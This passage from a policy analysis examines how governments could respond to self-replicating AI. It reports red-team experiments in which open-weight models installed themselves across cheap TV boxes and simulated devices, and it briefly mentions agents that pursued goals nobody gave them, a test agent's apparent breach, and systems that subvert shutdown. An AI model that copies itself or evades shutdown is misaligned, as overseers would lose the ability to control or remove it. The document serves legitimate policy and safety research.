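The review also suggested a crime of "failure to prevent". A company would commit this crime if a model it had developed did something harmful and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone meant to break into a computer. The offence would also give Australian police a crime to investigate when they ask another country for evidence, though that country might refuse if its own law had no similar offence.

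No court or prosecutor appears to have decided whether OpenAI broke existing Australian law. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says the agent did not break any current law, but reports that the federal police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Australia can make it an offence to break into an Australian computer from abroad, and its courts can try the case. But most of the evidence and the staff who ran the test are probably in the United States, so Australian police would need American help.

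### The US–China incident channel

A government that found a copy on a server in a rival country would need a way to tell that country's government, especially if it was considering disabling the server. The other government could easily mistake the shutdown for an attack.

At their summit in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue about advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries had begun the dialogue and were setting up the channel. Each country would use the channel to promptly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models, according to *США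 и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (Report, 2026), which cites the official text of his speech.

Bessent also expects the two sides to exchange methods in future talks for testing models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He separately told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from their talks included this.

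As publicly described, the channel would carry warnings but would not oblige either country to switch anything off. It might also carry few warnings. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, and neither does the White House accord. A new federal group, the Super Intelligence Force, is designing ways to report incidents, but it isn't a regulator and cannot compel companies to use them. The Commerce Department's testing centre has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. In China, the internet regulator has recently demanded safeguards against loss of control, but several ministries share responsibility and no single body specialises in AI safety.

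The channel could still be useful in the rented-server case if the third country were China. Chinese authorities can make a domestic hosting company close an account quickly, and they would have a reason to do so if they believed the copy also endangered China. The US government would have to share enough evidence to convince them, which might include details of an American company's most advanced model. It may hesitate to do that if it regards China as its main competitor in AI.

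### Planning for an emergency

RAND, an American research organisation, has published two studies of what governments could do after losing control of an AI system. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), by Michael Vermeer, examines three last resorts against a system that has spread around the world: exploding nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, shutting down the internet, and releasing other AI programs to hunt the rogue one or compete with it for computers. Vermeer found that existing tools might well not work, and that the first two options would do enormous damage to the people they were supposed to protect.

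*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), from RAND's European branch, recommends that governments and developers prepare jointly to detect an incident, alert the right people and contain the system. Bollinger and colleagues propose an international monitoring body, independent of the developers, that would combine public information with data from AI safety institutes. No government has to follow either recommendation.

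The less dramatic plans are much more promising because they would help while there were still few copies. Police needed more than two years to prepare the Emotet takedown, partly because they had to find the servers and agree on who would do what. Governments cannot find a future copy's servers in advance, but they can agree on roles and procedures. They could keep a list of people at the large cloud companies who can suspend an account at night, settle what evidence those companies will accept, and rehearse a simultaneous shutdown in several countries. Most of this needs no new treaty. But in most countries, a hosting company that ignored a request to suspend an account would still face no penalty unless police had a warrant or a legal power like the one in German law.

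## Does current policy underestimate replication risk?

Critics who think governments take self-copying AI too lightly rely on four claims. No single text seems to set out all of them, so this list combines arguments from companies, researchers and campaigners:

1. AI systems can replicate without human help, or soon will.
2. Once copies have spread, removing them is slow or impossible.
3. Present rules act mainly on a known developer, and mostly after harm.
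4. Binding rules made in advance would lower the risk at an acceptable cost.

Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied internet worms since the early 2000s, expects self-replicating models to arrive. But he told Engadget, in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, that the right response looks much like ordinary computer security.

### Can a model spread without help?

In a forecast published on 12 October 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, estimated that a small open-weight model that fits on cheap household devices could be able to replicate by the end of the year if such models keep improving at their past rate. The model would carry its own weights from device to device, so it would not need a data centre.

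Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes the experiments behind the forecast. Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, set up a working model server on eight of nine kinds of hardware. The researchers also ran one of Google's Gemma models across 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each and together produced 0.39 tokens per second.

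In the third experiment, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, had to spread through a network of eight simulated Android devices and start a model on each. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. But GLM-5.2 did not copy itself. Its weights take up more than a terabyte, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the devices. None of the other open-weight models completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's help. No model tested was both small enough to run on the devices and able to spread reliably.

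The devices also had a debugging port that let anyone in without a password. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that running a small model on cheap TVs "does not a security crisis make". In Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs*, he calls the work an interesting technical paper with more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration". Bailey doubts the word "self-replicating" fits, because the researchers split the model across several boxes. He expects a real AI botnet to install a small program on each device that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network.

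Tests of separate skills have a similar weakness. UK AISI does not claim that a model passing every component task in its replication benchmark could carry out the whole process.

The best reply relies on the trend. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates models for AI labs and governments, would have put the danger date around summer 2027, only about half a year after Anthropic's. Copies may also get better at spreading without any retraining. When the 9-billion-parameter model passed notes to its successors, its success rate at setting up a server rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*. The trend makes replication on badly protected devices plausible within a year or two, but it is not enough evidence to predict the month.

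Sceptics also argue that a model would run short of hardware and money. Anthropic's figures partly support them. It based its estimate on Kimwolf, a botnet that hijacked more than two million devices, mostly TV boxes. A fleet of that size could run about 133,000 copies of a model, or one for about every 15 devices. The fleet's combined computing power would equal at most about 40 H100s, a common data-centre GPU. Renting that many H100s at $2.50 to $4 an hour each would cost roughly $73,000 to $117,000 a month.

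Each copy would be extremely slow. At 0.39 tokens per second, a command with 500 tokens of reasoning takes about 21 minutes, and a task with 300 such steps takes four and a half days.

This limits the copies' reasoning, but not necessarily the damage they could do. The 2016 Mirai botnet used routers and cameras with hardly any computing power to flood a major internet company with traffic, which took many well-known websites offline. The owners of the hijacked devices would also pay for the electricity. A model could earn money by selling its work on a freelancing site, or steal people's accounts with AI companies and run there, as TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* reports. But those companies could cut off a model running on stolen accounts.

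### Removing copies that have spread

A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive had given a much more dramatic warning in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei (2026) worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", and he put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

News reports often leave out his condition that the swarm be about as misaligned as the agents in the Hugging Face breach (as ready to pursue goals nobody gave them) but considerably more capable. The period he gave runs from March to September 2027, so nobody could yet say in early December whether he was right.

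The October report supports a weaker claim. Its researchers compared their replicator to fruit flies and to a "digital slime mold", which would spread over days and live on insecure devices. They mentioned but did not demonstrate faster possibilities, such as a model that breaks into data centres. They warned that such a system would be hard to stop because it has "no centralized point to shut off". In CBS News' *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices*, they advise preparing for a world where replicators are "here to stay".

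Slow copying gives defenders time. Suppose the number of copies doubles every five days and nobody intervenes. One copy then becomes about 131,000 after 17 doublings:

17 × 5 days = 85 days

During that time, devices that normally stream films would be sending one another files of several gigabytes. According to TechRadar, Anthropic thinks this helps defenders, because a worm that copies itself faster is easier to notice. Internet providers could then warn infected customers and limit them to a short list of safe websites, as some did against Mirai. Bailey adds that misbehaving agents would struggle against hardened devices.

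But Kimwolf reached two million devices with conventional methods, which suggests that defenders have not secured this kind of hardware. Most owners of a cheap TV box would never notice a slow copy running on it, and one surviving group of devices could start the spread again. Emotet, for example, came back within a year after police removed it through its control servers.

The evidence supports "slow" much better than "impossible", but it doesn't settle how much a persistent infection would matter. Security companies were still finding Conficker, a worm from 2008, more than ten years later, and the internet kept working. Replicators that survived at that level would be a nuisance, and would become a catastrophe only if they could do far more than the models in Anthropic's tests. The capabilities of the copies therefore matter more than their number.

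### What existing law already reaches

Some people who study the laws closely agree with the complaint that rules come too late. They include LawAI, in its proposals on reporting, and Gardhouse and colleagues, in their criticism of the AI Act.

Some rules apply before harm occurs, such as Article 55 of the AI Act and the duty in SB 53 to follow a safety framework. Criminal law also covers deliberate misuse, which may be the greater danger at present. Someone who releases a worm on purpose commits a crime, however much of the work the AI does. Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois said in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) that the biggest current threat was people using AI to improve their hacking, not AI going rogue.

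British consumer law is a better counterexample. Since April 2024, it has banned easily guessed default passwords on internet-connected products. Regulators can enforce the ban against the companies that make and sell the devices, before any worm exists and without knowing who trained the model. The ban could therefore help even against the altered open-weight model with no operator.

A ban on guessable passwords would not help with every device. Some of the TV boxes that Kimwolf used left the factory with the debugging port open, and the ban does not obviously cover a port that requires no password. It also does not secure devices that people bought years ago.

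The critics are right that AI law offers almost nothing once copies have left the developer's systems. But some binding rules apply before then, so the critics overstate the problem if they mean that none do.

### The price of acting early

Several advocates of early rules compare them to insurance. Down To Earth's *Cyber attacks?* points out that people insure a house without knowing whether it will flood, because waiting for proof is more expensive. Free Press Journal's *'Biological Risks May Soon Follow'* reports that Amodei called for binding regulation and mandatory safety tests in a June 2026 essay.

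Insurance is worth buying only at the right price. A rule pays for itself if

C < p × r × L

where C is its yearly cost, p is the yearly probability of a disaster without it, r is the share of that risk the rule removes, and L is the loss. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year and halves the risk. If the loss would be $200 billion, at the low end of Amodei's range, the rule is worthwhile once the probability exceeds 1% a year. If the loss would be $100 million, the rule is not worthwhile even if the disaster is certain. The cost and the effect are invented, but the calculation shows that the dispute is largely about how bad the worst case is.

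A rule might also remove much less risk than expected if legislators choose the wrong target. After the October report, they might define replication as a model copying its own weights. If Bailey is right about how a real AI botnet would work, most of its devices would hold only a small program without weights, so the definition would not cover them. A duty to keep hacking tests off the internet is safer in this respect because it does not depend on predicting how the copying will work.

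#### Rivalry with China

Another objection is that domestic rules would let China take the lead. In *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down* (Das, 2026), Pankit Desai, who runs the security company Sequretek, says that if the United States stops, "maybe China will go ahead". Amodei partly agrees. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, he wants democracies to keep as large a lead as possible and considers a global agreement to pause development "unlikely".

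Replication makes this objection stronger in one way. Chinese companies make the Qwen models and GLM-5.2 and publish their weights. If the US government required American developers to test open-weight models before release, someone who wanted to build a worm could still download a Chinese model.

However, many useful precautions would not slow a country down much. An American company that isolates its hacking tests loses some time but keeps its lead. China also has reasons to cooperate, because a worm that infects cheap TV boxes would infect Chinese ones too. Senator Bernie Sanders made a similar point about superintelligence, saying that an AI that escapes human control would be "humanity's problem" (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Could Face 20 Years In Jail*).

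#### Power for governments and large firms

Critics of a shutdown regime can point to June 2026, when the Commerce Department cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes the department's grounds as "undefined national security concerns".

Large companies could gain power as well. ETV Bharat reports that influential people in the White House and Silicon Valley accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of stoking fear to protect their market dominance from smaller rivals. Even if the accusation is false, a costly approval process would favor rich companies because they can more easily afford it.

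Both dangers depend on how much discretion a rule gives officials. If every release needs a government licence, officials can delay a company they dislike, and small companies may not have the money to wait. A fixed rule, such as one requiring developers to stop a test after a containment alarm, gives officials much less room for favouritism. The case for binding rules is therefore stronger for specific precautions than for general powers of approval.

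### Anthropic's warnings and its interests

Much of the recent evidence comes from one company, Anthropic, which was preparing to go public. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion, about twice its valuation in the previous funding round.

Press reports have mixed up two of Anthropic's warnings. Tom's Hardware attributes the "existential risks to humanity" in the company's prospectus to Anthropic's finding about a self-replicating worm. The dates don't fit, because newspapers were quoting that phrase by 30 September and the report on worms came out on 12 October. The public version of the prospectus does mention replication. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a warning about AI systems that are "misused,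 replicated, weaponized" or given a high degree of autonomy. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* has a heading on "self-replicating tech", but the text under it is about models passing on their flaws to later models they help build. None of the passages quoted in these reports warns of a worm.

A prospectus is also weak evidence of what a company believes. American securities law requires companies to tell investors about risks, and a company that omits one may be sued, so its lawyers include even remote risks. The red team's report is better evidence because it describes experiments. Outsiders could repeat many of them because the models are open-weight, but Chandrasekaran cautioned in October that nobody had independently verified the work.

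The warning could help Anthropic in at least two ways. It makes the company's technology seem powerful shortly before a share sale. It also concerns open-weight models, which compete with the closed models Anthropic sells, so stricter rules on publishing weights would hurt its rivals more.

Other motives point the opposite way. Anthropic admits in its prospectus that a serious incident at any AI company could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, which would hurt its own sales. Canal thinks the labs are mostly worried about one another's recklessness, though his own company would probably gain from more testing. People who play down the danger have interests too. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors* reports that Jensen Huang called the labs' fears a "distraction", and he runs Nvidia, which sells AI chips. Axios' *Claude could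 be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that campaigners at the Future of Life Institute planned to spend up to $8 million on advertising for AI regulation.

#### High damage thresholds

Anthropic's warnings fit awkwardly with the bill it has lobbied for, whose threshold is an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The botnet in Amodei's forecast would easily qualify, but a smaller one might not. Sony, one of the companies that Mirai's operators attacked, estimated that it lost about $2.7 million in net revenue, or about 0.3% of the $1 billion threshold. The damage across all of Mirai's victims was larger, but a botnet could still cause a lot of disruption without meeting the bill's threshold.

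A model that had already copied itself between real companies' servers might not meet the test either, unless an evaluator could show that a disaster was imminent. That threshold would be too high for investigating the first signs of replication, though it is defensible for a measure as drastic as blocking a product. The bill would also require regular outside evaluations, whether or not any damage had occurred.

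The evidence ties this threshold to Anthropic, not to the AI industry in general. OpenAI's proposal for California, which would make developers monitor their models for break-ins, sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

### Who underestimates the risk?

It is hard to prove that governments believe replication risk is smaller than the evidence suggests, because nobody knows how large the risk is. Jessica Ji of CSET says in Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) that the likelihood is "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed". Weak policy can also have causes other than underestimating the risk.

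The Trump administration comes closest to underestimating the risk. The president called the AI companies' concerns "a hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", and his administration urges the industry to police itself. Laboratory results rule out a hoax, though they do not show that a takeover of the internet is near. But the administration's actions are less dismissive than its language. In June it cut off foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models on security grounds, and it later agreed with China on a channel for reporting AI incidents.

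The United Kingdom, by contrast, lacks a bill rather than evidence. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, who built the replication benchmark at the government's AI Security Institute, call uncontrollable replication a "critical safety risk", yet the government still relies on companies' promises. Another alarming experiment would probably change little, because officials already know about the danger.

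China also names replication as a risk in guidance that does not bind companies. Its state media dismissed Anthropic's warning as "a response to Chinese competition", but conceded that AI development needs monitoring before humans lose control.

The EU has a binding rule but may lack the means to enforce it. Shortly before the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, researchers and campaigners wrote to its president, Ursula von der Leyen, and to Henna Virkkunen, asking them to use those powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, said the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). She wanted officials to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, and not to ignore loss of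 control just because no visible "warning shot" had occurred.

Four of those months had passed by early December, and the Commission had sent information requests but announced no fine or restriction against a model developer. Touzet said only about 35 people at the AI Office worked on enforcement. The Commission counted 145 staff in all, with 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team. It has proposed 38 more staff, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

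Enforcement is also politically risky. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". The Commission could hesitate to fine OpenAI even if it judged the risk of replication correctly.

The US government underestimates replication risk in much of what it says. The UK government and the EU have taken the risk seriously in writing, but they have not backed this up with a law or enough staff.

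### Which remedy answers which claim

| Remedy | Claim it answers | Status in early December 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication tests before release | Systems can replicate | Mostly voluntary | Others can alter an open-weight model after the test |
| Better device security and limits on infected customers' access | Copies are hard to remove | Some binding rules, such as Britain's on passwords | Old devices stay insecure |
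| Independent evaluators inside companies | Rules act after harm | Pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI | Depends on the companies' consent |
| International red line on replication | Rules in one country are not enough | Proposal | Hard to define and verify |
| Criminal ban on superintelligence | Developers will build systems nobody can control | Bill in Congress | Does not clearly cover small models |

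#### Tests and evaluators

Testing before release works best for a closed model. If the test shows that the model can replicate, the developer can tighten security and keep the model on its own servers. The developer of an open-weight model has fewer options. It can train the model to refuse, but EquiStamp's work with the research group FAR.AI found that nearly any method available online can remove such safeguards. The developer may then have to delay publication or keep the weights private. The tests would also have to cover small models, which fall below the size thresholds in current laws.

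The embedded evaluators Amodei proposes would help earlier, while a company is still training and testing a model. These outsiders would have access similar to an employee's, check whether the company keeps its safety promises, and report incidents. He compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has committed to admitting such evaluators, Sam Altman has said OpenAI will do the same, and Amodei wants governments to require it of other companies. An evaluator at OpenAI might have questioned the decision to let the June test continue. Without a law, a company could withdraw evaluators' access when it became inconvenient.

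#### Red lines

A red line is a limit that no developer may cross, whatever the benefits. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates, called for an international agreement on AI red lines by the end of 2026. Governments had apparently not reached such an agreement by early December.

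Such a line is hard to draw. The Beijing wording prohibits an ability that ordinary open-weight models already showed in the first Fudan study, so a treaty that applied it literally would outlaw models that people around the world have already downloaded. A treaty that prohibited conduct, such as running a replication test on a network connected to the internet, would be easier to obey and enforce, but it would do less to stop someone from misusing a published model.

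#### The Sanders bill

The most far-reaching proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligent systems and pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval before deploying advanced systems. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be ordered to dissolve, a penalty that MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* calls the "corporate death penalty".

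Several current employees of AI companies support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, says that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games" (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

The bill's main difficulty is its definition, which covers systems that match or exceed human thinking across a broad range of tasks, but also systems with dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the banned traits. The sponsors could reply that this is why they want a pause now. But American courts can strike down a criminal law that does not make clear what it forbids, and a developer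 facing 20 years in prison would challenge the bill on that ground.

The ban is also poorly suited to replication. A 9-billion-parameter model that spreads through TV boxes is far from superintelligent, and press descriptions of the bill do not list replication among the banned capabilities. Prosecutors might argue that a model with no off switch subverts shutdown, but they would still need a developer to charge. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls to stop superintelligence abroad, but these measures would not remove weights that are already public. The bill was also unlikely from the start to pass Congress.
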